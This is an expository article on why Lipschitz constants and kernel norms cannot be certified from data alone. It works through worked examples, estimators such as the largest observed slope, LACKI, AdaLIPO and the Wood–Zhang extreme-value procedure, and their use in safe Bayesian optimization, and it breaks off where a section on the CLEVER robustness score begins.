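# Estimating Lipschitz constants and kernel norms from data, and why data alone cannot certify them

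## What a regularity constant is and why safety guarantees need one

A regularity constant is a number that limits how irregular an unknown function can be. Such constants appear wherever people want a guarantee about untried situations, such as a new setting for a car's steering controller, a new patch of ground for a planetary rover, or a new stimulation setting for a patient. The unknown function, called the target function here, assigns each situation a number that matters for safety, for example a hazard score that must stay low or a safety margin that must stay high. Nobody has a formula for it, so engineers learn its values by trying settings and measuring the results, with some error. A bad trial can wreck the equipment or hurt someone.

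The literature mostly uses two constants. The Lipschitz constant limits how steep the target function can be, and the kernel norm limits its overall roughness, relative to a chosen measure of similarity between inputs. Safety proofs assume that one or both are known. For example, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) prove in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that their learning agent will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe state, and they test it on Martian terrain data. Their proof assumes that the safety function has a "known Lipschitz constant", so anyone who wants to run the method on a real rover has to supply that number.

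Measurements alone cannot prove that a function stays within a safe limit between the measured points. Suppose a hazard score must not exceed 0.5, and exact measurements give 0.2 at one setting and 0.14 at a setting nearby. The score could still exceed 0.5 between them, even if the function is continuous, because a continuous function can rise to any height and come back down within any gap, however narrow. More measurements narrow the gaps but leave the same problem in each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if an agent can learn only by trying actions, any untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster". Baritompa and Stephens (1996) showed a related limit in *Global optimization requires global information*. Without global information, a deterministic algorithm must sample a dense set (points arbitrarily close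 to every point of the domain) to find a function's best value, and adding randomness does not remove this limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the consequence for control, which is that no one can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

A regularity constant is the usual way to make the structural assumption. It is a compact statement about all points, including untried ones.

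### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The function's values at two inputs x and x′ can differ by at most L times the distance |x − x′|. For a smooth function on an interval, L is the largest absolute value of the slope on that interval. When the input consists of several settings, another measure of distance replaces |x − x′|, and the size of L depends on how the settings are scaled.

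In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra test car while it drove laps. They rescaled each controller parameter to run from 0 to 1, and their first safety margin was 2 metres minus the car's largest deviation from its planned path. In the first experiment, which tuned one parameter, they set the Lipschitz constant of that margin to 4. They thus assumed that moving the parameter by a tenth of its range changes the largest deviation by at most 40 centimetres.

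A simpler function will serve for the arithmetic from here on. Take a single setting x between 0 and 1 and the hazard score

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.1 sin(2πx), with a safety limit of 0.5.

We call this the test function. It rises from 0.2 to 0.3, falls to 0.1 and returns to 0.2, so it never comes near the limit. Its slope, 0.2π cos(2πx), is steepest where the cosine is 1 or −1, so L = 0.2π, about 0.628.

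Adding a triangular spike of height 0.5 and half-width 0.00001, centred on x = 0.7, raises the hazard there from 0.105 to 0.605, well over the limit. The sides of the spike climb 0.5 over a distance of 0.00001, making the Lipschitz constant about 50,000. The function is unchanged outside a strip that covers one fifty-thousandth of the interval.

*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) uses this sensitivity to motivate a different measure. A single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly constant everywhere else, so the constant is needlessly pessimistic for estimating how much data is needed to learn a function well on average. In the test function, the spike raises the Lipschitz constant from 0.628 to 50,000 but raises the average steepness, taken as the mean absolute slope over the interval, only from 0.4 to about 1.4. For safety,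 however, a measure that barely reflects the spike is no use, because the spike is the only place where the hazard exceeds the limit.

### Kernels and the kernel norm

The second constant takes longer to define. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives a similarity score to each pair of inputs. The most common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart; the length scale ℓ sets how fast. Hold one input fixed at a centre c and let the other vary, and the kernel traces a smooth bump around c. Adding several such bumps, each with its own weight α, produces a great variety of functions:

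f(x) = α₁k(x, c₁) + α₂k(x, c₂) + … + αₙk(x, cₙ).

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of all these finite sums together with the functions that they approach in the limit. The kernel norm of a finite sum, written ‖f‖, comes from a double sum over its weights and centres:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ).

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula in this finite form, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives it with infinitely many terms. A function is a kernel only if the double sum is never negative, so the square root always exists.

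The norm penalizes rapid change, as an example with two bumps shows. Suppose ℓ = 0.1 and we want a function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another, built from one bump at each point. If the points are 0.3 apart, the bumps hardly overlap, so weights close to +1 and −1 are enough, and the norm is about 1.4. If the points are only 0.01 apart, the bumps nearly cancel each other, so the weights must grow to about +200 and −200, and the norm is about 20. The second norm is larger because the function makes the same change over a distance thirty times shorter.

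The two constants are connected. In an RKHS, the difference between two function values obeys

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x′), where d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

The quantity d is a distance that the kernel itself defines: it is the norm of the difference between the bump at x and the bump at x′, which the double-sum formula gives at once with weights +1 and −1. For the squared-exponential kernel, d is never larger than |x − x′|/ℓ, so a function with kernel norm B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. Tokmak and colleagues use the kernel distance in exactly this role and drop the separate Lipschitz constant from their method. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) likewise derives Lipschitz continuity from a bounded norm for squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, the latter a family that allows rougher functions. (The roughest Matérn kernel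 is an exception: there the inequality only limits the change by a multiple of the square root of the distance.)

A finite Lipschitz constant does not imply a finite kernel norm. The test function with the triangular spike has a Lipschitz constant of about 50,000, but it has no finite squared-exponential norm, because the spike has corners and every function in the squared-exponential space is smooth. By the inequality above, even a rounded spike of the same height and width would need a norm of at least 5,000 at ℓ = 0.1.

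Kernel norms enter safety guarantees mostly through error bands. SafeOpt, the 2015 method that founded this line of work, fits the measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every input. The error band is the prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the versions with a valid proof, that multiple is the assumed bound on the kernel norm plus a term for noise. If the assumed bound is too low, the band may not contain the target function. Tokmak and colleagues give a toy problem in which too low a norm leads the algorithm to run an unsafe experiment.

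### From a constant to a safety verdict

Fiedler and colleagues found no way to get a numerical upper bound on the kernel norm from the knowledge engineers actually have, so they built a method whose safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting in few trials, using a statistical model to choose each next trial. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires that no trial break a safety limit. Their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), uses the model to choose which safe setting to try next, but not to determine which settings are safe.

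The rule needs three ingredients: an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant, a bound E on the size of any measurement error, and a starting set of inputs that someone already knows to be safe. The paper treats f as a performance value that must stay above a threshold h. After a measurement y at an input x₀, a new input x joins the safe set, the inputs from which the method may pick its next trial, if

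y − E − L · |x − x₀| ≥ h.

A hazard score must stay below its limit, which flips the signs. With the limit at 0.5, x joins the safe set if

y + E + L · |x − x₀| ≤ 0.5.

The true hazard at x₀ is at most y + E, because the measurement error is at most E. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, the hazard at x exceeds the hazard at x₀ by at most L · |x − x₀|. Adding these bounds gives f(x) ≤ y + E + L · |x − x₀| ≤ 0.5, so every input that joins the set is safe. The starting inputs were safe by assumption, so by induction the method never tries an unsafe one.

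This argument uses no probability. If L and E are correct, the guarantee always holds, whatever the statistical model does, so engineers can retune the model mid-run without affecting safety. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that the limit need not be linear in distance. Any known, continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero can replace L times the distance, but the argument requires some such function.

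One exact measurement of the test function at x = 0.5 gives 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.3 below the limit. With L = 0.628, the rule certifies every input within 0.3/0.628, or about 0.48, of the measured point, which covers nearly the whole interval. At x = 0.7, for example, the distance is 0.2, so the hazard can be at most 0.2 + 0.628 × 0.2, or about 0.33. Measurement noise shrinks the radius, but a reading of 0.21 with errors of up to 0.02 would still leave a margin of 0.27 and a radius of 0.43.

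With the spike in place, the measurement at x = 0.5 is still 0.2, so the same arithmetic still certifies x = 0.7 as safe, even though the hazard there is 0.605. The rule is valid, but the assumed constant is too small. The true constant is about 50,000, and with that value the same measurement certifies a radius of only 0.3/50,000 = 0.000006.

An underestimate of L is therefore dangerous, and it cannot be detected from the data at x = 0.5. A very large L guards against this danger but can make the search impractical. Even if the spike does not exist, getting from 0.5 to the neighbourhood of 0.7 in the steps that L = 50,000 permits would take about 28,000 exact measurements. LoSBO works on a finite grid of candidate settings, and with a grid spacing of 0.01, any L above 30 gives a radius too small to reach the next grid point, so the method can only keep measuring its starting point. Fiedler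 and colleagues describe the same effect for the kernel norm, where too large a bound leaves the algorithm "getting stuck". In the method of Murali and colleagues, an inflated L also loosens the error bound for each estimate, even at places the agent has visited. That bound contains the product of L and the width of the averaging window, and for a fixed window the product does not shrink with more data.

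### The circularity problem

We need the regularity constant to bound safety at untried points, but learning it requires data from those points. This circularity problem has a logical form and a practical one.

L is the maximum (strictly, the supremum) of the slopes between all pairs of inputs. Measurements determine the slopes only between sampled inputs, so they give a lower bound on L, and an unsampled pair could have a steeper slope. In the test function, the exact values at 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.2 and 0.141, a slope of magnitude 0.59, so L is at least 0.59. This is close to the true constant of 0.628, but the same two values would give the same bound if the spike were present and the true constant were 50,000. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, notes that in simulation experiments no one can estimate an upper bound on the constant while some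 inputs remain unsampled, though a lower confidence bound is feasible. He offers this as a remark about what a supremum is, and proving it for every possible estimator takes more work.

The practical problem would remain even if an experimenter could sample as densely as she liked. Fiedler and colleagues cite several methods for estimating L from data, but set them aside for problems with hard safety limits. Estimating L requires querying the target function, and those queries must already be safe. In the example, detecting the spike requires a measurement within 0.00001 of x = 0.7, but a measurement within about 0.000002 of the centre would cause the accident. A measurement slightly further out, on the spike's lower slopes, would reveal the danger safely, but to know beforehand that it is safe, the experimenter needs a certified bound at that point, which requires L.

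An agent that starts from a known safe set still needs a regularity constant. Without a starting set, the agent could not certify any state as safe at the outset, so its first action would be unconstrained, as Murali and colleagues explain. The set constrains that first action, but it does not bound how quickly safety can change outside the set. Murali and colleagues prefer the Lipschitz constant to the kernel norm partly because it "can be more intuitive to estimate based on data". That comparison is true, but the Lipschitz constant is still difficult to estimate. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that LoSBO needs a known upper bound on L and that finding one in practice "is not trivial".

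### Functions one holds and processes one does not

Some Lipschitz constants can be computed, but this depends on having the function itself, not just data sampled from it. People get confused when they assume the others can be computed too.

Someone who has a function's formula or code can examine it without consequences. The constant of the test function came from differentiating a sine, and the constant of the spike came from dividing its height by its half-width, so neither required any measurements. A neural network with known weights can be examined in the same way. If each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a function of slope at most 1, no layer can stretch a distance by more than its matrix's largest stretching factor. The product of these factors is therefore a certified upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Two layers with factors 3 and 2 give a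 bound of 6, though the true constant may be much smaller.

Fiedler and colleagues were in this position in their own experiments. They generated the target functions themselves, evaluated each on a fine grid, and multiplied the steepest slope they found by 1.1 to allow for the grid spacing. This is reasonable for smooth functions that they had generated and could evaluate without risk. For the test function with the spike, the same method would return about 0.69 unless a grid point fell on the spike.

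Nobody has the exact function that describes how a car handles on a road. Menn and colleagues chose constants both for a simulation and for a real car. In simulation, they combined a grid of points with domain knowledge and arrived at 10 for the margin on path deviation and 3 for a second margin that guards against oscillation. On the real car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations, using 4 and 1.5 in the first experiment and 10 and 1.5 in the second. The car broke no safety limit in either experiment, over 15 and 13 iterations, but runs this short would probably have looked the same with constants that were somewhat too low. Menn and colleagues say that engineers can judge whether such assumptions are realistic but typically cannot prove them, and that a gap between simulation and reality always remains. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), summarizing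 the LoSBO work in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as possible sources of a constant and leave practitioners to judge case by case.

The two kinds of function are easiest to confuse when a model is used in place of the real system. A neural network trained to predict the hazard score from measurements that all miss the spike may fit every measurement and have a provable Lipschitz constant of 1. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the network, and the real hazard still has its spike. Applying the bound to the real hazard would require knowing how far the network's predictions can be off at untested inputs.

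The problem is harder still for the gravest hazards, because the target function may not be measurable even at the inputs one tries. In Plaut and colleagues' work, this function is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step. They assume a Lipschitz-like constant L that limits how much this chance falls when an agent copies the right action from a similar situation. Their algorithm, which can ask a mentor for help, does not need to know L. They note that a real-world observer sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. Even the slope between two tried points therefore cannot be measured directly.

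## Estimating a Lipschitz constant from the steepest observed slope

Engineers who need a Lipschitz constant but have only measurements usually compute the slope between every pair of measured points and take the largest. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, remark that many published algorithms use some variant of this estimator. For exact values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), the estimate is

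L̂ = the largest value of |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of different points.

Without noise, L̂ is a lower bound on the true constant L, because L̂ is the slope of one of the pairs and, by definition, no pair has a slope above L.

Measuring the test function at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 gives 55 pairs. With a single setting, only the ten neighbouring pairs matter, because the slope between two more distant points is an average of the neighbouring slopes between them. Those ten slopes have magnitudes of 0.588, 0.363 or 0, so L̂ = 0.588, about 6% below the true 0.628. The estimate falls short because the curve is steepest at 0, 0.5 and 1, while a line between two measured points averages the slope over the gap. For a smooth function, the shortfall shrinks quickly as the points get closer together. With 101 evenly spaced points, L̂ is 0.6279 and L is 0.6283.

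### Correcting for noise

Errors in the measurements can push the largest slope above L. If two readings of the test function are taken 0.001 apart, and one is 0.001 too high and the other 0.001 too low, the errors can add 0.002/0.001 = 2 to the slope. The estimate could then reach 2.63 for a function whose constant is 0.628. The same errors could add only 0.02 at the eleven points above, but 20 at a spacing of 0.0001, so the uncorrected estimate gets worse as the data get denser. The inflated estimate can't be relied on as an upper bound either, because its size depends on the noise and the spacing.

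The usual repair needs a bound E on the size of any error. Subtract 2E from each difference before dividing:

The estimate L̂ is the largest value of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E) / |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs, or 0 if every such value is negative.

Two errors of at most E can widen the gap between two readings by at most 2E. So |yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E is at most |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|, which is at most L · |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The corrected L̂ is therefore again a lower estimate. With eleven readings of the test function and E = 0.001, the corrected L̂ is between 0.57 and 0.59 whatever the errors are.

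Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, extended this correction to uncertain inputs. They wanted to check whether a newly observed trajectory could have come from a system known only from earlier noisy recordings. If each recorded input may be off by up to s, the true distance between two inputs can exceed the recorded distance by up to 2s, so their formula adds 2s to the denominator. The formula subtracts only twice the measurement-error bound, but their model also includes a bounded random disturbance that acts on the system at every step. A guaranteed lower estimate requires subtracting twice the sum of the two bounds. They also claim that enough data bring the estimate close to the true constant with high probability, but the learning-theory result they cite limits the share of pairs steeper than the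 estimate, not the estimate's distance from the true constant.

The proof above fails if E is too small, but if E is too large, the estimate stays below the true Lipschitz constant however many measurements we take. For example, if the errors never exceed 0.001 but we set E = 0.002 to be cautious, the corrected estimate for the test function can never exceed about 0.60.

Normally distributed errors have no bound, so this correction does not apply to them. Keslin handles that case for simulations that one can run repeatedly at the same input. For each candidate constant λ, he finds the function closest to the averaged results among those with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, measuring distance in units of the estimated noise. If that distance exceeds a cutoff, he rejects λ. The smallest λ he does not reject is the lower confidence bound. He can set the cutoff without knowing the true function,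 because that function's distance from the averages has a known probability distribution. At 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the true constant at most 5% of the time.

Keslin proves that, as the number of sampled inputs grows, the probability of rejecting any λ below the true constant approaches 1. He assumes normal noise with a variance that stays between two positive limits, a closed and bounded set of inputs, more than three runs at each sampled input, and inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That distribution must also give some chance of sampling inputs where the function is steep, because otherwise a flatter function would fit the results equally well.

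He suggests that accepting a lower confidence level makes the bound overshoot more often, so that "in some sense" it becomes an upper bound. But the bound cannot exceed the steepest slope between the averages at any confidence level, because some function with that Lipschitz constant passes exactly through all the averages, so the procedure never rejects that value. Lowering the confidence level therefore does not help if no sampled input lies on the spike.

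### Multiplying the estimate

Since the largest slope errs on the low side, an obvious remedy is to multiply it by a factor greater than 1. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute over-estimates of this kind to Roman Strongin, who used them in a 1973 paper on global optimization, the search for a function's best value over its whole domain. On the test function, a factor of 1.1 raises the estimate from 0.588 to 0.647, above the true constant of 0.628. Fiedler and colleagues used the same factor on their fine grids.

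With the spike, the estimate depends on where the points fall. The eleven points happen to include x = 0.7, the centre of the spike, where the reading is 0.605. The steepest slope becomes 5.0, and multiplying by 1.1 gives 5.5, about 9,000 times too small. If that point were at 0.71 instead, all eleven readings would miss the spike, the steepest slope would again be 0.588, and the estimate would be 0.647, about 77,000 times too small.

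Multiplying the steepest observed slope by a larger factor does not make the estimate reliable. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid Strongin's over-estimates because they are "provably unreliable, even for globally Lipschitz functions". They cite a proof in *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990), which Hansen, Jaumard and Lu published as a journal article in 1992. The paper constructs a class of functions of one variable for which a search that relies on a multiple of the largest slope between successive evaluation points misses the global optimum, even if the multiple is arbitrarily large. Such a search uses the constant to decide which regions cannot contain the optimum. If the constant is too low, the search can discard the region that does contain the optimum and never collect the measurements that would have corrected the constant.

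Any multiple of the largest observed slope can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. For example, the test function equals 0.2 at 0, 0.5 and 1. If we measure it only at those points, the largest observed slope is 0, and so is any multiple of it.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (2021) adds a fixed margin to its slope estimate to guard against underestimating the Lipschitz constant L. It studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a noisy reward each time. The method computes the largest slope between estimated mean rewards in each of a series of earlier problems and ranks these slopes. It then takes a value some way down the ranking, which makes it less sensitive to a single noisy outlier, and adds the margin. If the constant is too low, the learner's losses can keep growing almost in proportion to time. The performance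 guarantee requires the margin to exceed a number that appears in the assumptions, so the user has to get that number from somewhere other than the slopes.

Chakrabarty and colleagues took another route and fitted a probability distribution to all the observed slopes, to estimate where it ends.

### Estimates that update as data arrive

The largest observed slope is easy to update. Each new measurement requires computing only its slopes to the earlier ones, and the estimate either rises or stays the same. Two methods use this running estimate within a larger algorithm.

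LACKI (lazily adapted constant kinky inference), which Calliess and colleagues introduced in 2020 for users who do not know the Lipschitz constant L, estimates L from the steepest observed slope in the same data that it uses to predict. It is based on Lipschitz interpolation, which draws a cone upwards and a cone downwards from every measurement, with sides of slope L. At a new input x, the upper limit is the smallest value of yᵢ + L · |x − xᵢ| over the data, the lower limit is the largest value of yᵢ − L · |x − xᵢ|, and the prediction is halfway between them. If L is large enough, widening the limits by the noise bound E gives a band that is certain to contain the target function.

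Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, proved that if the user sets L at or above the true constant, the largest prediction error anywhere in the domain tends to zero in probability as the sampled inputs fill the domain. The measurement errors must be independent and bounded, and they must sometimes come arbitrarily close to the bound in both directions. The same work proves a consistency result for LACKI with bounded noise, whereas the 2020 result covered only exact measurements. These theorems concern the predictions, whose convergence does not show whether the estimated constant has reached the true one yet.

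In the example, the estimated constant is 0.588 when the ten original points and the one at 0.71 are all measured exactly. The measurement at 0.71 is 0.103, so the upper limit at x = 0.7 is 0.103 + 0.588 × 0.01, or about 0.109. The hazard there is 0.605, well above this limit.

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, estimate the constant while searching for a function's maximum. Their algorithm, AdaLIPO, tries a uniformly random point with some fixed probability, and otherwise tries a point that could still be the maximum given the current estimate. The estimate is the smallest value in a grid fixed in advance, such as the powers of 2, that is at least as large as the steepest slope observed so far. On a curve like the test function, the steepest observed slope always stays below L, but rounding up can bring the estimate past L after finitely many measurements.

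For exact measurements at t uniformly random points, Malherbe and Vayatis prove that

P(estimate ≥ L) ≥ 1 − (1 − Γ)^⌊t/2⌋,

where ⌊t/2⌋ is t/2 rounded down. To define Γ, take the smallest candidate that is at least L and step down to the candidate just below it. Γ is the probability that a random pair of points has a slope above that lower candidate. The exponent appears because t points make t/2 separate pairs, and a single sufficiently steep pair is enough to lift the estimate past L.

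For the test function and powers of 2, the relevant candidates are 0.5 and 1. About 16% of random pairs have a slope above 0.5, so 36 measurements give at least a 95% probability that the estimate is 1 or more. A finer grid is more accurate but needs more measurements, a trade-off that Malherbe and Vayatis describe in general terms. If each candidate is 1.1 times the last, the relevant ones are 0.621 and 0.683. The final estimate is then only 9% too high, but fewer than 1% of pairs have a slope above 0.621, so reaching the same 95% probability takes about 700 measurements.

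With the spike, the candidates are 32,768 and 65,536, and Γ drops to roughly 4 in 10 billion. The formula then gives about 16 billion measurements. This estimate is pessimistic because the formula ignores most of the pairs. In practice, about 300,000 random points would usually include two on the same side of the spike, which is enough. But Γ depends on the unknown function, so a user with 36 measurements cannot tell from the formula whether 36 are enough.

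### How many measurements it takes

Chakrabarty and colleagues give a rate for the largest slope itself. Let the input have d dimensions, and draw n exact measurements at uniformly random points. For small enough δ, they show that some pair has a slope of at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ with a probability of at least

1 − 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where C₀ and κ are positive constants. They assume that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that it is as steep somewhere within the region the data span as it is anywhere. For the function 1.5 sin(q), for example, it is enough that the data span zero, where the slope is greatest.

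The proof starts from the point where the slope reaches L. The slope between two samples is nearly L if both lie close to that point, on opposite sides of it, and nearly in line with the direction of steepest change. Each sample must therefore fall in a narrow cone whose volume shrinks like δ^(2d−1), and the number of samples has to grow like the inverse of that volume. With δ = 0.1 and κ left out, this gives 10 samples in one dimension, 1,000 in two and a billion in five.

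The theorem does not cover the triangular spike because it has corners. It does cover a spike with rounded corners, but C₀ depends on how sharply the function bends. For a spike this narrow, C₀ is so large that the result is informative only when δ is around 0.00001 or less. Two functions that satisfy the assumptions can therefore need vastly different amounts of data.

That rate applies only to exact measurements. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (2023), also by Huang, Roberts and Calliess, derives lower bounds on the number of samples needed, with and without noise. It also proposes LCLS, an estimator that uses least-squares regression. Fitting to many readings at once averages out the errors, whereas the largest slope depends on a single pair. LCLS converges to the true constant under general noise assumptions and needs little or no prior knowledge of the function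 or the noise distribution, so it suits people who cannot justify a value of E. Huang and colleagues also show that it is computationally faster than earlier methods that have convergence proofs.

A rough calculation shows how much noise increases the number of measurements needed. Suppose we fit a flat surface to all the readings in a patch of radius h around the steepest point. The function's curvature distorts the fitted slope by an amount proportional to h, so an accuracy of ε requires h to be about ε. If the measurements are exact, a few in the patch are enough, and covering the whole d-dimensional domain at that density takes about 1/ε^d of them. If they are noisy, the errors distort the slope by about σ/(h√m), where σ is the typical error and m is the number of readings in the patch. Reducing this distortion to ε takes about σ²/ε⁴ readings in the patch, or σ²/ε^(d+4) across the domain.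 With σ and the curvature set to 1, an accuracy of 0.1 in three dimensions takes about 1,000 exact measurements or 10 million noisy ones.

Malherbe and Vayatis prove that dimension makes the problem harder for every function, including the gentle ones. For any function on the d-dimensional unit cube with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that a random pair has a slope above r · L is at most 5 exp(−cdr²), where c is a fixed positive constant. Since t points make fewer than t² pairs, t has to grow at least like exp(cdr²/2) before a slope that steep is likely to appear. For AdaLIPO, r is the candidate just below L divided by L. (The exponent printed in the paper has this ratio upside down, which does not follow from the inequality, but the growth is exponential in d either way.)

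Slopes between random points in many dimensions tend to be much smaller than the Lipschitz constant L, because the points lie far apart while the function's values at them differ little. Consider a hazard score that rises by 1 over the range of one setting and does not depend on 99 others, so that L = 1. Two random combinations of settings typically differ by about a third in the setting that matters but are about 4 units apart, so the slope between them is around 0.08. An experimenter who changes that one setting alone sees the full slope of 1. If she doesn't know which setting matters, she can measure one combination and then change each of the 100 settings slightly in turn. These 101 exact measurements give the slope at that place in every direction. Finding the place where the slope is greatest is still hard, and noise limits how small her changes can be.

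## Extrapolating to the maximum slope with extreme-value theory

The largest observed slope usually falls short of the Lipschitz constant, but the other large slopes can help estimate by how much. The true maximum is probably close to the largest observed slope if the others cluster just below it, but may be well above it if they thin out gradually. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples, provides a way to estimate the maximum from this pattern. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, and AI researchers have used it to forecast rare failures of language models.

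### Which distributions maxima can follow

Draw a batch of n slopes at random and write down the largest. A second batch gives a slightly different maximum, and many batches give a whole distribution of maxima. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem limits the forms that this distribution can take. Suppose that, as n grows, the distribution of the maximum settles towards a fixed form once we shift and rescale it, and that this form is not a single point. Then it belongs to one of three families. Each has a location a and a positive scale b, and two of them also have a positive shape c. The probability that the maximum is at most y is

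- Gumbel: exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)) for every y;
- Fréchet: exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)) for y above a, and 0 below it;
- reverse Weibull: exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards.

The Gumbel and Fréchet families allow arbitrarily large values, but the reverse Weibull family has an upper bound a. The slopes of a function with Lipschitz constant L are at most L. This rules out a Fréchet limit, which arises only when the values have no upper bound, and suggests a reverse Weibull limit, whose location a is then L.

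The maxima approach a reverse Weibull distribution when the share of slopes within ε of the ceiling shrinks like a power of ε, and the exponent is the shape c. If the function is steepest at a very sharp point, the share can shrink faster than any power, and the maxima then approach a Gumbel distribution even though the slopes have a ceiling.

### The Wood and Zhang procedure

Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, showed that the largest slope in a fixed-size sample approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution, and they estimated L by the fitted location parameter.

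1. Choose a small distance α. Draw random pairs of inputs no more than α apart and compute the slope of each pair.
2. Record the largest slope in the batch.
3. Repeat with fresh pairs until there are many batch maxima.
4. Find the a, b and c that best fit the maxima, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the recorded maxima are most probable.
5. Take the fitted a as the estimate of L.

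The fitted a can exceed every slope in the data, but it can still be too high or too low, so it is neither a lower bound nor a certified upper bound.

*Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (2025) states the conditions for convergence in a lemma taken from earlier work. The estimate tends to the true constant if α shrinks to zero while the size of each batch and the number of batches grow without limit. α must shrink because a wide gap between two points averages out the steepest places. On the test function, the slope between two points 0.1 apart never exceeds 0.618. The batches must grow because the extreme-value theorem holds in the limit of large batches, and there must be many of them because fitting three parameters takes many maxima.

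Noise makes the first condition harder to meet, because errors inflate the slopes of close pairs the most. The procedure therefore works much better for functions that can be evaluated exactly, such as a formula or a simulator, than for measurements of a physical system.

### The test function, with and without the spike

For very close pairs, the slope of the test function is nearly its local slope, 0.628 · |cos 2πx|. If x is uniformly random, the share of points whose local slope is within a fraction ε of the maximum is (2/π) · arccos(1 − ε), which is about 0.9√ε for small ε. About 9% of points come within 1% of the maximum, and about 0.9% come within 0.01% of it. The share falls as the square root of ε, so the shape is 1/2. (Pairs at random distances up to α must be close together as well as near a steep place, which raises the shape to 1 very near the ceiling.)

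When the shape parameter is this low, the batch maxima cluster just below L. With 50 batches of 20 local slopes, a typical batch maximum is only 0.14% below L, and the largest of all 1,000 slopes is typically within one part in a million of L. The largest slope alone is therefore an excellent estimate here, and extrapolation can improve it very little.

However, the fit becomes unreliable. For a shape below 1, the reverse Weibull density rises to infinity at its ceiling a. If the fitting program moves a down towards the largest recorded maximum, the likelihood grows without limit, so there is no best fit. The estimate can collapse onto the largest observed slope, which is the lower estimate the procedure was meant to improve. This can happen whatever the true shape, because the program can try shapes below 1 on any data. Bartkutė and Sakalauskas (2008), in *The method of three-parameter Weibull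 distribution estimation*, treated the mirror-image case, a distribution with a floor. They found that the likelihood can have several peaks and worked out conditions for locating them so that the estimation does not fail.

High shapes cause a different problem, because the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues where there are no data. If a function of d settings is steepest at one smooth peak, the share of inputs whose slope is within ε of the maximum shrinks like ε^(d/2), so the shape is d/2, or 5 for ten settings. At that shape, the ceiling lies 4.4 standard deviations above the average batch maximum, and even the largest of 500 batch maxima typically falls about 1.3 standard deviations short of it. Wang, Peng and colleagues point out in *Maximum Penalized Likelihood Estimation for the Endpoint and Exponent of a Distribution* that inference about an endpoint can use only a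 few of the largest observations in a sample, so a large data set contributes much less than its size suggests.

The added spike covers a strip of width 0.00002, so 1,000 uniformly random points all miss it with probability 0.99998^1000, or about 0.98. Every slope then comes from the smooth part of the function, so the maxima agree closely and the fit returns about 0.628 with a tiny margin of error. The true constant is roughly 80,000 times larger. In the other 2% of cases, the sample contains an obvious local slope near 50,000.

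The theorem concerns batches that grow without limit, so this does not contradict it. A batch would need about 35,000 points to have an even chance of including one on the spike, and batches of 20 do not show that the limit is still far away. The margin of error does not show this either, because it measures how much the estimate would vary across new points drawn the same way, which would probably miss the spike too.

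### CLEVER, a robustness score for neural networks

The best-known use of this method is on image classifiers, networks that compute a score for every class and pick the class with the highest score. A change to an image too slight for people to notice can often change the classifier's answer, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the method to estimate how large a change to an image the classifier can withstand, whatever method an attacker uses.

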